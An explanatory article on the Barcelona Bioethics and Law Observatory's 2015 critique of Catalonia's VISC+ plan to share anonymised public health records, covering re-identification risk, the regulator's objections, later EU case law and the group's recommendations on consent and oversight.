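# Itziar de Lecuona and the Bioethics and Law Observatory's 2015 document on health big data

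## What was VISC+, and how did the Observatory and Itziar de Lecuona come to oppose it?

VISC+ was a plan by the Catalan government (the Generalitat) to open the records of the public health service to researchers, companies and others after removing details that identify patients. Its formal name was *Més Valor a la Informació de Salut de Catalunya*, roughly "more value for Catalonia's health information". AQuAS, the Catalan public agency for health quality and assessment, promoted the plan and presented it publicly in July 2014. Under the original design, a private company would run the service and look for customers.

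In January 2015 the Bioethics and Law Observatory of the University of Barcelona (the Observatory) published *Document sobre bioètica i Big Data de salut* (Llàcer, Casado and Buisan, 2015; "the document"), a critique whose immediate target was VISC+. Itziar de Lecuona, a lecturer in public health at the same university, was one of its thirty named contributors. She had already attacked VISC+ in the press.

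When a doctor records a diagnosis to treat a patient, any later use of that record for another purpose, such as a drug study or a market report, is called secondary use. Data-protection law restricts secondary use through purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use personal data only for specified, legitimate purposes set in advance. Spanish law in 2014 treated later scientific or statistical use as compatible with the original purpose. For research on clinical records, however, it required either the patient's express consent, meaning explicit agreement beforehand to that particular use, or anonymisation of the data, after which nobody can link them to a person.

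VISC+ relied mainly on anonymisation. Pseudonymisation, a weaker technique, replaces the patient's name with a code, which anyone who holds the additional information can still trace back to the patient. Re-identification means linking a nameless record back to the patient. Big data means using algorithms to analyse very large data sets to find correlations, predict trends and support decisions.

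### From the patient's record to the client

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), the regulator that examined VISC+, gave the fullest account of VISC+'s design in an opinion of 23 July 2014 (Autoridad Catalana de Protección de Datos, *CNS 34/2014*, 2014). The data came from 32 files held by three public bodies: the Health Department (19), the Catalan Health Service (10) and the Catalan Health Institute (3). Most of the files contained health data, but a few had little to do with patients, including a register of teaching staff.

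Llàcer and colleagues singled out two sources, SIDIAP and HC3. SIDIAP is a database for primary care research. HC3, the more sensitive of the two, is Catalonia's shared clinical record, which lets clinicians anywhere in the public network see what colleagues elsewhere have recorded about a patient. It contains diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, each patient's identity and social circumstances, and some genetic diagnoses. The group wrote that when the Generalitat introduced HC3, nobody told citizens that the same data might later be used for other purposes, including commercial ones.

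The three public bodies would then commission AQuAS to process their files. AQuAS would remove the identifying details and pass the remaining data to the contractor, which would supply it to the final clients.

The APDCAT described a procedure in which AQuAS would delete names, other direct identifiers and genetic information. It would then make indirect identifiers less precise, replacing a date of birth with a year and an exact height or weight with a range. Each patient would have the same code in every data set, so that a prescription in one file could still be matched with a diagnosis in another. The contractor would recalculate the code for each client, so that two clients could not join their extracts.

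The plan described this as anonymisation, and the APDCAT approved of the separate codes. But the draft agreement between AQuAS and the three public bodies also covered cases where an analysis revealed a danger to a patient's health. AQuAS would then alert the body responsible for the file, which could re-identify the patient. Somebody inside the health administration therefore had to keep the means to re-identify patients, so the scheme looks more like pseudonymisation, at least within the administration.

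The technical specification allowed the contractor to serve public health providers, researchers, life-science companies, citizens and their associations, firms that specialise in reusing data, and "other recipients". These clients could choose from a catalogue of free open data, paid subsets for a particular research project, licences to exploit the data, standard and custom reports, and services to improve the management of care. There were three levels of approval. The first covered "low-risk" clients, which included life-science companies as well as universities and hospitals. Their requests counted as approved in advance unless somebody objected.

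Under a second route, AQuAS could give identifiable records directly to a final client, provided the client produced the patients' consent and an audit of its own data protection.

Josep Maria Argimon, the director of AQuAS, said VISC+ aimed to speed up research and improve care. La Vanguardia gave the example of a team asking for seven years of data on 200,000 patients to check whether a drug raises the risk of bleeding inside the skull. Argimon denied that the agency sold health data, which would be illegal, and said it charged for the exploitation of anonymised data. *Bioètica i 'big data' en salut* (Casado, Llàcer and Buisan, 2015), a press dossier that the University of Barcelona compiled in February 2015, reproduces the La Vanguardia article and most of the other coverage of the affair.

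### The tender

AQuAS planned to award the work through a public-private partnership contract. El Periódico reported the main conditions on 30 January 2015. Bidders could be single companies or consortia, and they needed more than 100 employees and four million euros of turnover from similar projects over four years. The contract could last up to ten years. The winner could subcontract up to 40% of the work and bring in foreign partners.

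Besides the computing work, the contractor would build the catalogue of services, test it against the market, draw up a marketing plan and channel demand from Spain and abroad, according to the specification that the APDCAT reviewed. It would not own the data but would have the right to use, combine and exploit them to sell VISC+ products. The APDCAT noticed that the criteria for scoring bids apparently gave no points for how a bidder would manage security.

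The newspapers give a figure of about 25 million euros over eight years but disagree on what it represented. El País described it as the value of the contract. El Mundo and ABC wrote that the Generalitat hoped to obtain 25 million from the arrangement, but each also described the sum differently in the same article. El Mundo called it the value of the award, and ABC called it the investment first planned for the project. The APDCAT's opinion contains no price, and none of these reports quotes the tender's financial clause.

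Investment seems the most likely reading. La Vanguardia wrote that the original plan had counted on a large private investment, and when AQuAS later dropped the private partner, the agency said its own investment would be limited. There could still have been payments in the other direction, since Llàcer and colleagues understood that the contractor would receive the data in exchange for a price or fee. The eight years and the ten given by El Periódico are compatible if ten was only the maximum.

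### What the regulator objected to

AQuAS had asked the APDCAT only whether the security measures complied with the law, but the APDCAT's response went further. It first complained that it had received no general description of the project, only a set of papers that were not always consistent with each other. It also recommended a privacy impact assessment, which Spanish law did not yet require.

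The APDCAT's central objection was that the VISC+ papers were vague about who would get which data, and why. Some papers confined VISC+ to "medical research and evaluation", without explaining what evaluation meant. Others allowed nearly every purpose for which the law permits access to clinical records, from teaching to the inspection of health centres. None of the papers specified which types of client could use which kinds of data for which purposes, or whether the data had to be anonymous in each case. The APDCAT also found it hard to accept that a citizens' association or certain companies should see identifiable records, even with consent.

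Several objections concerned particular clauses:

- The contract promised that the contractor would never handle personal data. Other passages had the contractor help to verify the anonymisation, and gave it a sample of the data from which to design the process.
- If a request carried a risk of re-identification, the managing committee of AQuAS could authorise it. The APDCAT rejected this. Where such a risk exists, the agency must refuse the request or add safeguards that remove the risk.
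- The agreement swept in any future file of interest for medical research, including files that did not exist yet and whose contents nobody could know.
- On the route for identifiable data, clients were supposed to collect the consent of patients whose records they had no access to. The APDCAT could not see how they would find these people.

Several of these points were based on a general warning that cross-referencing data from different origins can make a person identifiable even after anonymisation. The Observatory later developed this argument much further.

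The APDCAT's opinion raised objections to VISC+ but did not find it unlawful. It confirmed that truly anonymised records could go to researchers without consent, said the papers it reviewed showed a clear intention to offer the strongest security guarantees, and asked for more clarity and precision. El País called the opinion unfavourable and El Periódico called it harsh, which fits the objections but is a little unfair to the conclusions. Santiago Farré, who headed the APDCAT's legal department, told El País that the project was legal. He added that as more and more information can be linked, any anonymised data may stop being anonymous.

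### Parliament stops the tender

The first political complaints came from Isabel Vallet, a deputy of the CUP, a small, left-wing, pro-independence party. In October 2014 newspapers reported the regulator's doubts, and on 30 October the Catalan Parliament passed Motion 150/X, proposed by the green-left coalition ICV-EUiA. The motion temporarily halted the tender and called for a public debate first. The Catalan ombudsman had begun to look into the matter that month.

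Newspapers differed on how large the majority was. El País, writing within days of the vote, reported that most of the parliamentary groups had voted in favour. Three months later, ABC wrote that the vote had been unanimous, El Periódico wrote that all the groups had sent the plan back, and El Mundo wrote that every party had supported the motion, including CiU, the federation then in government. The later reports agree with one another, but El País published closest to the vote, and without the official record the size of the majority remains uncertain.

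De Lecuona criticized VISC+ in the same El País article, which a health workers' association reposted on 2 November 2014. El País identified her as a member of the clinical research ethics committee of the Hospital Clínic, a large hospital in Barcelona. "There has been no social debate," she said. She argued that the administration has to protect people and their data but was doing exactly the opposite. She also said that there was an emerging business behind VISC+, and that its promoters were using claims of effectiveness and efficiency to disguise a project based on the premise that all of health can be made profitable.

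The first charge was hard to answer, because Parliament had just asked for a public debate, and the Generalitat's presentations to research groups and expert committees were not one. The second was stronger than anything the APDCAT had written, since the regulator had found both gaps in the protection and real effort. The contractor's marketing plan and its brief to seek customers abroad support what she said about the project's commercial side. They do not show that the talk of better research was a disguise, and Argimon's examples suggest that at least part of it was sincere.

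In the same article, her Observatory colleague Lídia Buisan objected that the Generalitat could not do this without the consent of citizens, whom it had not informed. Argimon held that patients could refuse to let their records be used. This amounts to an opt-out system, which uses everyone's data except those of people who object. Farré agreed with the critics that the project had to make the right to refuse clear. María Casado, the Observatory's director, remarked that the word "research" seemed to bless everything, like a sacrament, when much depends on what is being investigated and by whom.

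### The Observatory and its document

The Observatory studies the ethical, social and legal implications of new technologies, especially in biology and medicine. Its Opinion Group has existed since 1996 and had produced 22 documents by the time of the VISC+ dispute. According to Llàcer and colleagues, the group chooses a current subject that divides both society and the scientists involved, identifies the problems, compares the arguments and proposes recommendations by consensus. It writes for the public and the authorities as much as for other academics.

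The group was already drafting its text on health data when El Pais published the November article. In January Casado told the same newspaper that VISC+ was the last straw, and that the government could not bring in such a measure "through the back door". The Observatory presented the document on 29 January 2015, a few hours after AQuAS announced it was scaling back the project, so its criticisms apply to the original design.

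Three people coordinated the work. Maria Rosa Llàcer was a professor of civil law who directed a research group on private law, consumption and new technologies. Casado was a professor of legal philosophy and held the university's UNESCO Chair in Bioethics. Buisan was an anaesthetist with a doctorate in law. The list of contributors has thirty names, including theirs. La Vanguardia reported 33 professors, perhaps because it counted the three coordinators twice. Not all the contributors were professors, and besides many lawyers they included hospital doctors, a geneticist, a cell biologist and an anthropologist. None had a stated background in computer science, although much of the group's case rests on a technical claim about anonymisation, for which it cited outside specialists.

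Esther Mitjans, a professor of constitutional law, was a former director of the APDCAT, the authority whose opinion the group used against VISC+.

De Lecuona appears in the list as *professora lectora*, an early-career lecturing post, in the university's Department of Public Health. She belonged to the Observatory, the university's Bioethics Commission, the ethics committee of the Hospital Clínic, and an expert group on research integrity at the League of European Research Universities. She did not coordinate the document. Its sections are not individually signed and it includes no minority opinions, so readers cannot tell which passages she wrote or how far she agreed with each.

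The group's tone differs slightly from de Lecuona's. She had spoken of a business in disguise, whereas the group wrote that it wanted to alert citizens and public authorities to the risks of the new business model, not to reject it outright.

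## Why did the document warn against selling health data with the names removed?

Llàcer and colleagues argued that removing names from patients' records is not enough to justify selling the records, because a buyer with a second data set may be able to restore the names. When the group presented the document, Casado called anonymisation a "risky, imprudent, naive and even perverse" defence of VISC+. The group also complained about profiling and profit, and those complaints would apply even if no patient were ever re-identified.

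### The argument about anonymity

Data-protection law covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Once an organisation anonymises a record, the group wrote, the record becomes simply data and loses that protection. An agency can pass records that count as anonymous to a company without asking the patients, so the business of "adding value" to health records depends on anonymisation.

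The group argued that records without names often still identify one person. It held that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to re-identify most people in a data set. Someone can compare a hospital file without names to a file with names, such as a census, and look for rows where those three details match. If only one census row matches a patient's record, the name in that row is the patient's.

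The day before the document came out, speakers including Llàcer gave a simpler example at a debate on data protection held by the Barcelona bar association. If somebody published an anonymous statistic about the women who had led the association, anyone in the room could work out which women it described, because the portraits of past leaders on the walls were nearly all of men.

Re-identification also requires someone who wants to do it. The group thought such a person would be easy to find for health data, and mentioned economic, business and criminal motives. In an article that Casado and colleagues reproduce, El Periódico reported that technical and legal critics of VISC+ conceded that patients' identities have little commercial value. The critics said the commercial value is in lists of people with particular illnesses, and in how those illnesses progress. A drug company that wants to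 know how 10,000 patients responded to a treatment gains little from learning their names, but an employer or a blackmailer interested in one person could gain from identifying that person's record.

The group concluded that anonymisation is not a definitive solution and that large-scale analysis of health data needs another legal foundation. This follows from its premises, but the stronger claim in the Catalan text, that anonymisation is "plainly illusory", does not. In the English edition, the group writes only that anonymisation no longer guarantees privacy. How easily someone can re-identify a patient depends on what remains in the file. The group's own recommendations exempt some studies from consent if they use properly anonymised data with no possibility of re-identification, and no study could qualify if anonymisation were always an illusion.

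### A worked example

Take a postcode with 20,000 residents whose ages run evenly over 80 years. There are 2 × 365 × 80 = 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date. Each of a resident's 19,999 neighbours has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing that resident's combination, so the probability that none of them does is

(1 − 1/58,400)^19,999 ≈ 0.71.

About 14,200 of the 20,000 residents are therefore unique, and anyone who knows their sex, birth date and postcode can pick out their record.

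AQuAS planned to replace the birth date with the birth year. This leaves only 160 combinations, with about 125 people in each, so practically nobody is unique. Someone who compares the file with a census would find about 125 candidates for each record. Making the data coarser therefore works, at least against this method.

But a health record contains much more than age and sex. It might also show a diagnosis that one in 100 residents received that year, and the month of the diagnosis.

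| Details in the record, besides the postcode | Other residents who match, on average | Chance that nobody else matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and full birth date | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Sex and birth year | 125 | practically 0 |
| Sex, birth year and the diagnosis | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| Sex, birth year, the diagnosis and its month | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Two ordinary clinical details are enough to undo the coarsening. The calculation assumes that the illness affects all ages and both sexes equally and that diagnoses are spread evenly over the year. Real populations are less even, and the very old stand out more than people of 40. The result also depends on the postcode's population. With 60,000 residents, the 0.71 in the first row falls to 0.36.

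A record can also be unique in a file without having a name attached. A census does not list diagnoses, so a stranger who has only the census still has 125 candidates. But a relative, a colleague or an insurer with a claims file may already know the diagnosis and the month, and could use them to find the rest of the record. Coarsening therefore protects patients much better against strangers than against people who already know something about them.

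This was a difficulty for VISC+ because each client could use a constant code to follow a patient across data sets. A study lasting several years would link many dated prescriptions, tests and admissions. That detail makes the records useful for tracing a drug's side effects, but it also makes each patient's record distinctive. The APDCAT recommended that clients receive only the minimum data they need, even when the data are anonymised. It also wanted AQuAS to strictly limit the publication of open health data, except in broad aggregates.

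The group cited *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), by the American computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, for its claim about postcodes. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census figures that five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth probably made 87% of the US population unique. The group did not repeat the percentage or give an equivalent figure for Catalonia. Her result is historically important as a warning that deleting names is not enough, but it is weaker evidence against VISC+, which planned to delete full birth dates as well.

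### What Argimon replied

Argimon, the AQuAS director, admitted that someone might re-identify a patient but called the possibility "tiny". Casado replied that people who were "almost certain" that nobody could do it were confusing their wishes with reality. Neither offered a measurement in that exchange. One way to measure the risk would have been to give specialists a sample extract and count how many patients they could identify.

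Manel Medina, a computer architecture professor at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, explained to El País that because the codes change, no one could use them to link a second extract to the first. But a client can still match the records by their contents if both extracts contain the same birth year, diagnosis and months of admission.

Argimon told La Vanguardia that AQuAS was applying much stronger security than the rules require for health data. That security keeps intruders out, but it does little to stop a client who has received the file lawfully from comparing it with other data, which was the group's concern.

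### Harm without names

The group said that the mass analysis used to find a drug's side effects can also produce risk profiles, which a company could use to "justify" refusing someone insurance. The people affected might not know the profile exists. Buisan told El Periódico that such profiles could also guide decisions about patients' health care without their knowledge.

This does not require names. An insurer could study nameless records and find that people who take a certain pair of drugs in their forties tend to need expensive treatment in their fifties. It could then ask new applicants what medicines they take and reject those who take both, without re-identifying any patient. A rejected applicant might have moved to Catalonia only last year and not be in the data set, so keeping one's own record out of VISC+ would be no protection. This is a problem for the group, which relied heavily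 on individual consent as a remedy. Consent lets people control their own records, but not the conclusions a company draws from everyone else's.

The group insisted that these risks were neither hypothetical nor remote. As evidence, it said that a brief internet search turns up many companies that trade in data and build precise profiles by cross-referencing sources, but it did not name any insurer that had refused a customer because of Catalan health data.

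The VISC+ papers offered some protection, since even their broadest list of permitted purposes did not include setting insurance prices. But an insurer could still have commissioned a study that looked like epidemiology and used the results to set prices. The vagueness about purposes that the APDCAT criticised would have made this hard to prevent.

### Who gets the value?

AQuAS said it wanted to *posar en valor* the health service's data, which the English edition translates as "adding value". The group thought the phrase had two meanings. It could mean giving records to research, public health and teaching centres to advance knowledge and eventually improve care, which the group found perfectly legitimate and the law already allowed. It could also mean making the records available to companies whose work has little to do with those aims, so that the companies could make money from them.

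In the Catalan text, the group described the plain sale of citizens' health data to whichever company can profit from them as "the most likely scenario"; in the English edition, this became "a likely scenario". The group's main support for this forecast was the saying that "Big Data is big business", which is weak evidence. The contractor's marketing duties are better evidence that AQuAS intended to find paying customers, although they do not show that those customers would have used the data for anything other than research.

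Argimon's reply that AQuAS charged for exploiting anonymised data, and did not sell them, makes sense for part of the planned catalogue. A client who buys a report on how often a drug causes bleeding never sees a patient's record. But the catalogue also included paid subsets of data and licences to exploit them. A client who pays for a subset receives the records themselves, which is hard to distinguish from a sale except that the names have been removed. Argimon's defence therefore depends on how well the data are anonymised.

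He also argued that public-private collaboration lies behind every success that Catalan hospitals and researchers announce, "even if we don't want to see it". This is a fair objection to keeping companies out of medical research altogether, which the group did not ask for. It accepted profit as a lawful aim but denied that every other value and right should give way to it. De Lecuona had been less accommodating in the press.

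In its sharpest example, the group asked whether the health service would hand over databases of hepatitis C patients to help develop drugs that companies would then want to sell at €60,000 per treatment. New drugs for the disease had recently come on the market, and there was a bitter dispute in Spain over their price. In the group's scenario, the public pays twice, first for the care that generates the data and then for the drug at full price. A cure is a large benefit to patients, as a company could argue, but that does not settle how much a health service should pay for a drug developed with the help of its own records.

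The group complained that the VISC+ plan never clearly explained how any profit would reach citizens or the public health system. This objection holds even if nobody's privacy is harmed. The group asked for clear benefits in return for such valuable data, but did not propose a percentage, a price cap or a fund. It also rejected the idea that patients owe their data in exchange for free treatment, pointing out that the treatment would no longer be free if the health service demanded something in return.

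The group also warned that if opaque commercial uses made people distrust the health service, nobody would be able to use the data for legitimate epidemiology, research or teaching.

### The English example

The group's most serious factual claim was that various companies had identified people in supposedly anonymised records collected from 2005 to 2013 by the NHS Information Centre, which handled the English health service's data. The group wrote that this had harmed those people, for instance by raising their insurance premiums, though the English edition mentions only "changes" in premiums. The document gives no source for any of this. La Vanguardia repeated the claim the next day and presented it as the British health service's own discovery.

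The public record does not support the group's claim that companies re-identified patients. Sir Nick Partridge, a director of the body that succeeded the Information Centre, reviewed the centre's data releases over those years and published his findings in June 2014. He found serious lapses in how the centre had recorded and controlled what it gave out, but he reported no case of a company re-identifying patients. A review of an agency's files could easily have missed a company that did so quietly, so this does not prove that it never happened. But the group needed at least one documented case to state it as fact.

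The part about insurance probably comes from a different episode. In February 2014 the Daily Telegraph reported that the Staple Inn Actuarial Society had obtained 13 years of hospital data on 47 million patients. The society used the data to estimate how often people of different ages fall seriously ill, which helps insurers set prices for critical-illness cover. According to the newspaper, the society recommended higher prices for some customers.

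Working out prices from grouped data is not re-identification, because the actuaries needed to know only how many 45-year-olds have heart attacks, not which ones. People may well object to insurers using hospital records in this way, and the episode illustrates well the group's own warning about harm without names. If the group had this episode in mind, it weakened one of its better examples by calling it re-identification.

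It also wrote that the English authorities had suspended data transfers as a result. NHS England did postpone a programme in February 2014, but this was care.data, a plan to collect family doctors' records centrally. It announced the delay several days before the Telegraph's story, after doctors' organisations and others complained that patients had not had enough information. The delay is a good precedent for demanding a public debate before starting a project like VISC+, but it is not evidence that companies had re-identified anyone.

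### When are coded data personal?

The group wanted legislators to redefine "personal data", because people could remain identifiable after an organisation had removed everything that legally counted as personal. This was slightly unfair to the existing law. Under the 1995 European directive, a test of whether someone was identifiable already had to consider all the means that anyone was reasonably likely to use. A file without names was therefore not anonymous if a buyer could easily match it with a census. It was difficult to decide whose means counted, and the EU's highest court returned to this question in 2025.

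The case began with the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling them it would. Several complained, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice of the EU set the lower court's judgment aside on 4 September 2025 (*Press Release No 107/25*, 2025).

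The law firm Kennedys reports in *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* that pseudonymised data are not personal "in all cases and for every person". Their status depends on whether the recipient could identify people by means it is reasonably likely to use. The same file can therefore be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for the one that receives the coded copy. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a case note in the Global Privacy Law Review, calls this the "relative" approach.

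According to Clifford Chance (2025), in *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB*, however, the Court held that the duty to inform must be judged from the position of the organisation that collected the data, at the time of collection, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone.

The ruling came a decade too late for VISC+, but its reasoning can be applied to a scheme of that design. The health administration would be holding personal data, because it could trace a code back to a patient in an emergency. The same extract might be personal data for a client with a rich second data set but not for a client with no realistic way to find out who the patients were. In either case, the administration would have to tell patients who would receive their data if it already planned the transfer when it collected them. This supports the group's view that removing names does not settle the matter,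 but it is hard to reconcile with calling anonymisation plainly illusory, since a merely theoretical chance of re-identification does not make data personal.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative test of this kind to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive. Under the proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not realistically identify the person, even if somebody else could. The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS objected that a definition should set out what personal data are, "instead of what it is not", and that the new wording would probably add to legal uncertainty, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also opposed letting the Commission decide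 which data stop being personal after pseudonymisation.

The member states took their side. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reported that a compromise text of 21 May 2026 had deleted the Commission's test. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that it keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The governments still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission. Keeping the definition would not undo the 2025 judgment, because the Court reached its relative approach by interpreting the existing wording.

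## What did the document recommend on consent, transparency and public control?

Llàcer and colleagues accepted that a health service cannot ask patients for consent before every use of their records. They wanted it to do so before private uses, and wanted a public body outside the government to check what happened to the data. Their ten recommendations depend on the distinction between uses authorised by law and uses to which the patient has expressly consented.

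### Two grounds for using patient data

The law authorises the health service to use records for care, for managing and improving its services, and for scientific purposes, which the group took to include epidemiology, research and teaching. The group justified this by the public interest. Anyone who requests the data must still give reasons and keep it confidential.

The group made express consent the basis for using data for "strictly private" purposes, which it defined as those without an evident public interest. Its examples were developing the health, pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries and promoting and selling their products. Advertising a drug fits this definition, but developing one often serves an evident public interest, and the group required consent for both.

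The Catalan government had approved VISC+ by an *acord de Govern*, a cabinet decision that needs no vote in Parliament. The group considered this insufficient. Health legislation allowed records to be used only for care, research and administration, and a cabinet decision could not add further purposes. The group wanted a law to define how public and private partners may use health data.

The document asks only for "a law", but Casado asked for more in an El País article of January 2015, which Casado and colleagues reproduce. She said a measure like VISC+ required an organic law. In Spain, organic laws regulate fundamental rights and only the Spanish parliament can pass them, so her proposal would have taken the decision away from Catalonia.

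AQuAS could answer that anonymised records are not personal data, so researchers may receive them without a new law, as the APDCAT had accepted. The group's legal argument is strong only for clients whose purposes went beyond research, and for records that someone could still trace to a patient.

The group also insisted that agreeing to treatment is different from agreeing to the reuse of personal data. A sick person wants to get better, knows less than the doctor and has less power. If staff ask for personal data at that moment, the patient will probably assume that the treatment requires all of it. The group therefore wanted two separate consents, with very strict rules on how staff obtain them. Under its proposal, a hospital could not make public care conditional on consent to reuse, or use the occasion to collect extra data.

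### Complaints about VISC+

*Visc* is Catalan for "I live", so the project's name reads as "I live more". The group thought this name might mislead people asked for consent into believing that the project could bring only benefits. It compared this to an unfair practice and noted that data-protection law prohibits collecting data by unfair means. This is one of the group's weaker complaints, because it applies only to patients who are asked for consent, and the plan did not make clear how many that would be.

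The group had a stronger case when it objected that VISC+ treated very different purposes alike. It wanted the strictest protection for private purposes, and cited a 2014 opinion by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. According to that opinion, organisations should pass on personal data for commercial purposes only with explicit consent. Companies should also state which data they will use, why, for how long, and whether they will combine them with data from other sources. Because VISC+'s promoters used the word "research" so loosely, it was unclear whether a company needed patients' consent at all.

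The plan also lacked a privacy impact assessment, which the APDCAT had already recommended. The group wanted any law behind such a project to require one, and to cover ethical and social effects too. Even before VISC+, patients had received too little information about the shared clinical record, HC3. The new plan did not specify whether transferring their data would require their consent.

### Consent and its exceptions

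Recommendation 4 calls for strict purpose limitation. The health service would need express consent to use health data for any purpose other than the one it collected them for, and would have to give patients an effective way to agree or refuse. Consent for genetic data would have to be especially rigorous, because a genetic result can also reveal information about the patient's relatives.

Taken literally, this covers all research on clinical records, since doctors write those records to treat patients. But elsewhere in the document the group counts research among the uses that the law already permits. Recommendation 5 reduces the conflict by making exceptions for epidemiological studies, which examine how often diseases occur in a population and why. The group listed four kinds of study that would not need consent:

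- disease surveillance promoted by the authorities;
- studies of health registries that the authorities created or officially recognise;
- studies with properly anonymised data and no possibility of re-identification;
- observational public-health studies with minimal risk, where obtaining consent is impossible or extremely difficult.

A research ethics committee would have to approve the observational studies. The wording leaves it unclear whether the other three kinds would need approval too.

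The group did not resolve a conflict between its general argument and recommendation 4. Suppose a university wants to use hospital records to find out why some tumours resist a drug. The general argument would allow this without consent because the research is in the public interest. But recommendation 4 would require consent, because the research is not obviously epidemiology.

### Debate and public information

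In Recommendation 6, the group called for public information and debate, with an honest weighing of benefits and risks, before a government launches a project like VISC+. It reasoned that the data belong to citizens even when the administration holds them. In the Catalan text, citizens can give their opinion on whether to go ahead, while in the English edition they can "decide on whether to implement such a project", which is closer to a veto. Neither version proposes a procedure, such as a citizens' panel or a referendum, or explains what should happen if opinion is divided.

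Three other recommendations concern what the public and legislators need to understand. Recommendation 1 calls for a "culture of privacy", because collecting information about people gives the collector power over them. Recommendation 2 is for the authorities to teach citizens that anonymising data no longer guarantees, by itself, that the data can't be traced back to them. In a one-page summary, *Documento sobre bioética y Big Data de salud*, Llàcer, Casado and Buisan (2015) say more bluntly that nobody can guarantee anonymisation any more. Recommendation 3 is a warning that the legal concept of personal data needs a new definition.

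### Who controls the data

Recommendation 7 makes public bodies responsible for data governance, meaning control over how organisations process and manage the data. This includes security, how long the data are kept, and which other databases they may be combined with. The administration would have to anonymise the data itself, because it has duties of transparency and accountability that a contractor lacks. Under VISC+, AQuAS was to remove the names, but the contractor would have helped to verify the result.

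This would keep identifiable records away from the contractor. It would offer less protection against clients, who could still compare an extract with other data after receiving it. Limits on combining databases are hard to enforce once a company has its own copy, and the group did not propose keeping the data on a public computer system where clients could work on them.

Recommendation 8 would permit the commercial use of health data only if patients had given express consent and the plan showed clearly how the benefits would return to citizens. To enforce this, the group proposed an external body, independent of everyone involved and representative of Catalan society. It would supervise the files at every stage, trace where data had gone, look for conflicts of interest and malpractice, identify possible offences and publish its findings. It would also promote and apply an ethical code for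 reusing health data. Any citizen could ask it who had their data and for what purpose.

VISC+ had only internal governance, so the proposed body would have been a real addition. But the group did not specify who would appoint the body's members, how the body would divide its work with the APDCAT, or whether it could stop a project or only report on it.

The promise to individual citizens also conflicts with anonymisation. To tell a woman that a company has her record, the body must be able to find it in the company's file, which is impossible if the anonymisation is good enough. The administration would have to either keep a key that links patients to their coded records, which makes re-identification easier, or give a less personal answer, such as a list of every project that used the database containing her record.

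The remaining recommendations concern professionals. Recommendation 9 calls for more ethics training for people who look after the data, and states that anyone with access to the data has a duty to protect patients' rights. Recommendation 10 describes ethics committees, such as the one de Lecuona sat on, as the first line of defence for privacy. It states that their members should learn about the technical and legal sides of new technologies and avoid becoming mere cover for other people's interests.

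### Three cases

Under recommendation 5, researchers could use health data without patients' consent if the research is in the public interest, obtaining consent would be extremely difficult, the risk to patients is minimal and an ethics committee approves. For example, a university team studying whether a common drug causes internal bleeding might need several years of prescriptions and hospital admissions for 200,000 people. The research would be in the public interest, but asking so many patients, some of whom have died, would be extremely difficult.

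A company that wants the same records to develop a medicine would need express consent, because the group counted the development of the pharmaceutical industry as a private purpose. It would also have to show how citizens would benefit. But the exception for anonymised data in recommendation 5 applies regardless of who runs the study, so the company could carry out an epidemiological study without consent if nobody could re-identify the patients, and then use the results to develop its product.

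Using health data to set insurance prices is a strictly private purpose, so an insurer would need consent for that too. The group said the authorities must prevent companies, including medical insurers, from misusing data, and it treated non-discrimination as a basic principle of the health system. But none of the ten recommendations prohibits an insurer from using health data with consent. An insurer could offer a discount to customers who share their records, and people who refused would pay more.

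### Problems with the scheme

Given the group's doubts about anonymisation, little data would qualify for its exception for anonymised data, though a table of totals for large groups might. The other three exceptions do not mention anonymisation, so much public-health research could continue even under the strictest reading.

A harder problem is that public and private research often overlap. In February 2015 the board of AQuAS defended the original VISC+ design in La Vanguardia, in another article that Casado and colleagues reproduce. It said that half of the resources of Catalan research centres came from private sources, and that collaborations should be judged by their scientific quality and effect on health. The group knew of the overlap and wanted a law to deal with it, but offered no test for when consent should be required. If a drug company pays a university to study side effects,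 the need for consent could depend on who pays, who does the work, who profits or what the study is for. The study's purpose is the most sensible test, because the risk to patients and the benefit to the public can be the same whoever pays. It also fits the group's phrase "evident public interest".

Requiring consent can also damage research. Jack Tu and colleagues (2004), in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network*, described a registry that asked stroke patients or their families for permission. Even in its second phase, only about half of the eligible patients took part. In hospital, 6.9% of enrolled patients died, compared with 21.7% of those not enrolled. Including only consenting patients therefore made stroke look much less deadly than it was. The organisers spent about 500,000 Canadian dollars on consent over two years.

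The bias can be smaller or less predictable. In *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (2009), Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and found that people who consented often differed from those who did not, but not in a consistent direction. Researchers therefore cannot simply apply a standard correction.

The group's closest answer is its argument that secretive commercial use makes people distrust the health service and so obstructs legitimate research. If so, openness should plausibly persuade some people who would otherwise refuse consent, although the group gave no figures. Openness does not help with patients who die or go home before anyone can ask them. Recommendation 5 is a better solution for those cases, because it would exempt an officially recognised stroke registry from asking for consent.

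### The European Health Data Space

The European Union has since adopted its own scheme for the secondary use of health data, the European Health Data Space (EHDS), in Regulation (EU) 2025/327. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but its chapter on secondary use applies only from 26 March 2029, and for some kinds of data, including genetic data and data from clinical trials, only from 26 March 2031 (Article 105). Member states have until 26 March 2027 to tell the Commission which public bodies will decide on access (Article 55).

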